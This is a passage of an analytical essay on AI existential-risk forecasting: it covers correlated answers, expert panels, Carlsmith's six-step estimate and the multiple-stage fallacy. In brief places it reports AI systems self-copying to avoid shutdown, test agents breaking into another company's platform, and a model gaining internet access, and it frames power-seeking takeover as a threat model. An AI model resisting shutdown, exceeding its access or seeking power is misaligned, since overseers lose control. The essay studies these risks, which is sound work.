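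People also differ in how they handle very small probabilities. Another reader pointed out that when the researchers asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds instead of percentages, the estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff, replying in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected tournament participants less. But if one forecaster treats 1% as a very low number and another is willing to write 0.001%, the first will tend to give higher estimates on every topic.

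Some beliefs are also relevant to all of these dangers. Someone who thinks scattered survivors would nearly always rebuild has a good reason to give low extinction estimates for wars, pandemics and AI, and someone who distrusts governments in emergencies has a reason to give high ones. Heninger's four climate questions avoided this problem.

However, the same reader discussion quotes the tournament's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the people most and least worried about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result.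 A general factor could have more influence in those conditions. But two detailed models of AI could also produce similar forecasts for 2024 and different ones for 2080, so the pattern does not prove bias.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

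The group with the higher estimates of catastrophe was also more optimistic about climate technology. This is only weak evidence against a factor that makes people gloomy about everything, because the specialists who forecast hydrogen prices were probably not the ones who forecast AI risk. The accuracy scores also can't be used to decide whose long-run estimates to trust, because the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero.

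### Where worried and sceptical forecasters agree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks to study their disagreement. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant human extinction or a collapse that left the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

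The gap between the two groups' medians varied across related questions. If one overall sense of doom had determined every answer, the groups should have been far apart on most of them.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Someone develops "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
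| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups nearly agreed on the probability of such AI by 2100, but they may still have had different timelines, since someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both answer 90%. The last row suggests that they differed greatly about what would follow.

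The thousand-year question is better evidence against a single factor. It covered outcomes milder than extinction, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The sceptics thought it nearly as likely as the concerned group did that some such outcome would occur, but they spread the probability over many centuries. The groups differed mostly in how soon and how badly they expected things to go wrong.

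The institute did find that the groups disagreed on four questions that match parts of Heninger's list: how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether it would remain difficult to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The concerned group was more pessimistic on all four. But the institute had chosen these people because their overall estimates were so far apart, and people who differ that much overall must disagree about some of the reasons. The four answers might correlate much less in a sample that included people with intermediate estimates.

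The participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

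A general factor could explain that, since a p(doom) that comes from a feeling shouldn't change much with any test result. But the concerned participants did expect some evidence to matter, which suggests they were not just reporting a mood. For at least half the people in each group, the answer to some question was worth at least 5–10% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. In the institute's example of that much information, someone who starts at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring result, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. The opposite result would raise it to 29.7%.

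A few participants may also have reasoned in the order Heninger recommends, changing their p(doom) after learning something about governance. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that newly arrived, more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Such a starting point could look like a general factor in a survey, even if it involves no pessimism.

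One reader doubted that the groups' attitudes to theoretical arguments extend beyond AI. The reader argued that researchers would have to check whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, or only those concluding that AI is dangerous. Social influence may also matter, since one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks people would mostly treat their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but it could not rule out simple deference.

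### Speed and harm

Other forecasting studies also suggest that people differ consistently about the speed of change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments during 2025. Their views resembled those common in the AI safety community. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Those who expected such machines before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025.

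Epoch AI points out that people with shorter AI timelines don't necessarily forecast higher benchmark scores, though the correlation seems obvious. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone can hold that view and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress. The correlation has little to do with pessimism, since plenty of people see a high benchmark score as good news.

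The largest current source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and surveys the same people every month. It includes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 51% of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between forecasters and the rest to each forecaster's own uncertainty. The experts therefore disagree a lot, but this figure does not show whether the same people are the most pessimistic on every question. Two questions could each split the panel in half with quite different people on each side.

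Averages have the same limitation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts considered 24 AI risks and judged all of them more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the average probability by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of these risks. Numbers like these could come from experts who each worry about every risk, or from experts who each worry seriously about a different few.

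Two waves of the panel in spring 2026 covered topics close to Heninger's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The next wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered catastrophes and a smaller "harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

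Neither post reports how one person's answers correlate with each other, but comparing the three groups gives a hint.

| Group | Median chance of an AI harm event by 2050 | Share who expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% | 69.8% |
| Experts | 62% | 57.5% |
| Public | 35% | 42.0% |

The groups that were more optimistic about AI overall also thought a harm event was more likely. A general sense of doom would produce the opposite pattern. A more natural explanation is that superforecasters and experts expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. But the pattern among individuals can be the reverse of the pattern between groups, so individual correlations could still be closer to Heninger's guess.

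The panel's questions about catastrophe also help show how much correlation to expect in Heninger's proposed survey from people who are reasoning well. The institute asked for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and if it was rapid. For the period to 2100, the median expert gave 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. In written comments, both optimists and pessimists gave much the same reason as Kokotajlo, that society would have less time to adapt to rapid progress.

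Suppose two people accept those figures and differ only about how fast AI will progress. Leaving aside the panel's middle scenario, if the first gives rapid progress a 60% chance and the second gives it 10%, their overall risk estimates are 6.8% and 2.8%. A survey of people like these would find a strong correlation between timelines and p(doom), and none of it would come from mood. The institute could make the same calculation with each panelist's own figures, then check whether the actual correlation is larger than the calculated one. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first wave and the one on AGI timelines are enough people for this check.

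## How correlated answers change an overall risk estimate

Heninger gives no formula for combining answers to the sub-questions into a p(doom), so the calculations below are illustrations, and their numbers are invented unless attributed to a named source. The same answers can give very different totals depending on how they relate to each other.

### Combining one person's answers

For two events A and B, the chain rule of probability is

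P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the probability of B in a world where A has happened. A third event adds a third factor, its probability given both A and B. The rule holds for all events, but people can multiply the plain probabilities of A and B only if A makes no difference to B.

Judging each question on its own evidence does not make the events independent. Suppose someone gives an abrupt takeoff a 40% chance. They think governments would fail to enforce rules on AI 80% of the time after an abrupt takeoff and 30% of the time after a gradual one. By the chain rule, the chance of both an abrupt takeoff and failed enforcement is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Their overall probability of failed enforcement is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%, so treating the two events as independent would give 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

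The same dependence makes it less likely that at least one of the two goes wrong. With independent events that probability would be 70%, but here it is 58%, because the two bad outcomes occur together more often. So positive dependence raises the overall risk if a catastrophe requires every step to fail, and lowers it if any one failure is enough.

Heninger's nine questions show how large the effect can be. Treat each one as a coin flip that turns out badly half the time.

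| How the nine events relate | All nine bad | Three to six bad | All nine good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2% (1 in 512) | 82% | 0.2% |
| Correlated at one third | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The middle row assumes that one hidden condition, such as the competence of governments and AI companies, gives all nine questions the same chance of a bad outcome. That chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Each question by itself still has a 50% chance of a bad outcome, but every number of bad outcomes from zero to nine is now equally likely.

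If the hidden condition is real, someone who multiplies nine probabilities of one half underestimates the probability of the worst future by a factor of about fifty. But if the common factor is only a mood, someone who treats the events as correlated assigns too little probability to mixed futures and too much to the two extremes.

This mistake can even make p(doom) too low. If any one of the nine failures were enough for catastrophe, the risk would be 99.8% if they were independent and only 50% if they were perfectly correlated. But a gloomy mood would usually also raise the estimated probability of each failure, which raises the total in either case.

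### Combining a panel's answers

Suppose two experts consider six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe. One gives each step a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and the other gives each step 0.1. The first expert's overall estimate is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the second's is one in a million. The average of the two is about 27%. But if we average their answers to each step first, we get 0.5 six times, and the product is only 1.6%.

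The second method is equivalent to asking a third expert who gives moderate estimates for every step and never revises those estimates as earlier steps happen. The first method treats the two experts' views as rival accounts of the world, each equally likely to be right. The first step then has a 50% chance. If it happens, the odds become nine to one in favour of the pessimist's account, so the second step has an 82% chance. If the steps keep happening, the third has an 89% chance and each later one nearly 90%. Multiplying these probabilities gives an overall estimate of 27%.

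Suppose instead that the first expert gives 0.9 to steps one, three and five and 0.1 to the others, while the second does the reverse. The average for each step is still 0.5, but each expert's overall estimate is now 0.07%. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's overall estimate before pooling the results.

Pooling in this order preserves the correlation between a person's answers, whether or not it is justified. If the pessimist's six answers came from one gloomy feeling, the 27% counts that feeling six times. The figure also depends on a simple average, which one high estimate can dominate.

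A separate calculation shows how much independent information a set of correlated answers contains. If *n* answers have the same variance and every pair correlates at *r*, their average is as variable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. In Clearer Thinking's survey of concern about AI, the 16 ratings correlated at 0.48 on average. The formula gives 16/8.2, so they carry about as much independent information as two. More questions of the same kind would barely help, since the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.1.

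This treats whatever the answers share as noise, which is right if the shared part is a mood and the aim is to learn about AI. But someone who wants to measure the mood itself would find 16 correlated answers very useful.

The same limit applies to groups of experts who share errors. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds that when equally good experts' judgements all correlate at *r*, a large group provides at most 1/*r* times as much evidence as one member. The 0.48 can't show how many independent experts a panel is equivalent to, because it came from the same people's answers to different questions, and *r* is the correlation between different people's judgements of the same question.

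Shared errors also make unanimity less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels whose members are each right 70% of the time. If 14 members made errors independently, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In a one-factor model, that rises to about one in 2,000 when the hidden correlation is 0.2, and one in 66 when it is 0.5. The simulated advisers are AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for human experts who have read the same arguments.

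### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a much-discussed estimate of this kind in April 2021. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, such as scientific research or hacking. These systems also make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. An "existential catastrophe" here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

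| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
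| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

Carlsmith accounts for dependence with the chain rule, so each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the steps as unconditional claims. That suits Thorstad's aim of criticising the arguments for each step, but multiplying unconditional probabilities would not give the total. If each step can happen only after the ones before it, the last column of the table gives those unconditional probabilities, and their product is about 0.003%, while the correct total is 5%.

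Thorstad also identifies a good reason for answers to the third and fourth steps to correlate. The leading arguments for both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that many kinds of AI system would seek it. Thorstad thinks these arguments fail to show that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. A reader who agrees should lower both answers, while one who disagrees can reasonably keep both high, so the answers can correlate without a general factor of doom.

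However, Carlsmith's own estimate was sensitive to something like a general factor of doom. He writes that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on which considerations came to mind. A mood that made each of six answers only about one and a half times as high would raise their product roughly tenfold, enough to produce that swing.

Carlsmith also tried low figures for every step, which gave about 1%, and high figures for every step, which gave about 40%. When he sampled the steps from ranges instead, the range of results narrowed somewhat, as expected, since high answers to some questions can offset low answers to others. He warns that this sampling misses some correlations. The wider range applies to someone who is consistently hopeful or consistently gloomy, and also if one mistaken assumption affects every step.

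### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the systems' goals might prevent them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and people losing the ability to control their own lives.

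The paper calculates overall risk estimates for several imaginary people. Each layer's percentage is the chance that the layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
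| Believes most in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believes most in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |

The first three people answer as if they had a pure general factor of doom, and their estimates of the chance of destruction range from 0.01% to 66%. The estimates of the two people with mixed views are much closer together. The pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to the chance of survival, where the optimist's estimate is only about three times the pessimist's.

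Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the first two layers an 80% chance of saving humanity still needs the other two to work at least 75% of the time to keep the risk below 5%.

They also say that survival depends on whether the holes in one layer are independent of the holes in the others. Conditional probabilities account for this only if people change their answers as they imagine each layer failing. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with each layer working 80% of the time, or incompetent, with each layer working 20% of the time. Each layer by itself still has a 50% chance of working, as the moderate optimist thinks, but the chance that all four fail is 21%, more than three times the optimist's estimate.

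A good outcome on one question can also make a good outcome on another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a case in which early success at oversight prevents a ban on AI development. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system that could destroy a small city. Because no city is lost, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

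### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to cause human extinction, is a well-known critic of estimates with many steps. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he discusses an estimate from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

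Yudkowsky describes three errors people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They use unconditional probabilities, or try to use conditional ones but don't adjust them enough for the earlier stages having happened. They treat stages as necessary when the outcome could come about in other ways. They also tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so listing more stages lowers the overall estimate.

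The first error is the same one someone makes by averaging the two experts' estimates separately for each step. If Trump had already passed four difficult stages, Silver's view of his candidacy was probably wrong, and Trump was then more likely to pass the last two stages than he had seemed at the start.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give a total near 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimates came to 77% with three steps and about 69% with six, and he suspected that both were too low for the same reason.

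Carlsmith's report already lists much the same three errors. It also includes a shorter version with three steps, given probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The matching results are weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent. Carlsmith also warned that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things must happen.

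Soares thought Carlsmith should also try listing the conditions for survival. In one example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three to survive. If the three conditions tend to occur together, the chance of getting all of them could be as high as 50%. Positive dependence would therefore lower the risk in Soares's example, while it would raise the risk in Carlsmith's.

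In the same exchange, Carlsmith proposed that an underlying cause affecting several steps should become a step itself, which fits Heninger's procedure well. For Trump, the step would be whether he is a very effective campaigner, with some allowance for the chance that he wins even if he is not. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a fast takeoff or general incompetence in society. Someone could estimate the probability of such a cause, answer the other questions with and without it, and then average the totals, weighted by that probability. The earlier example of takeoff and enforcement does this on a small scale.

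But Carlsmith doubted that all the steps share a real cause. He wrote that the difficulty of alignment seems largely unrelated to when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he could find was that Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff" in general. That link concerns one person's judgement, and the events themselves may still be unrelated. It can justify raising several probabilities together only to the extent that Yudkowsky's being right on one question is evidence about his judgement on another.

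Soares thought that few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, and Carlsmith was already considering linking those steps more closely. Raising the probability of the fifth step from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%.

The word "fallacy" overstates the case against these estimates. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death, would let them be revived later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he saw no other plausible route to success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, but defended the method because businesses use it successfully to estimate how many potential customers will complete a purchase. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only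 two examples, which aren't enough to tell whether the method usually helps. Businesses can check their estimates against thousands of customers, though, which nobody can do for human extinction.

### Three questions in 2026

Recent evidence on three of the sub-questions points in different directions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That supports the gloomy answer on timelines and perhaps on takeoff. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's platform, which METR investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The incident supports the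 hopeful answer that smaller failures will come before catastrophic ones, but it is also bad news about how hard AI systems are to control. The evidence on governance is mixed. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026), but the audits start only in 2028. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one gained limited internet access. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for safety reasons, but it was voluntary, so it is little evidence of whether governments can enforce a rule. Someone following Heninger's procedure would record one gloomy answer and two mixed ones, then allow for the dependence between them. If AI research keeps its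 current pace, AI will advance much further before the first Illinois audit, so effective governance is less likely in that future than in a slower one.
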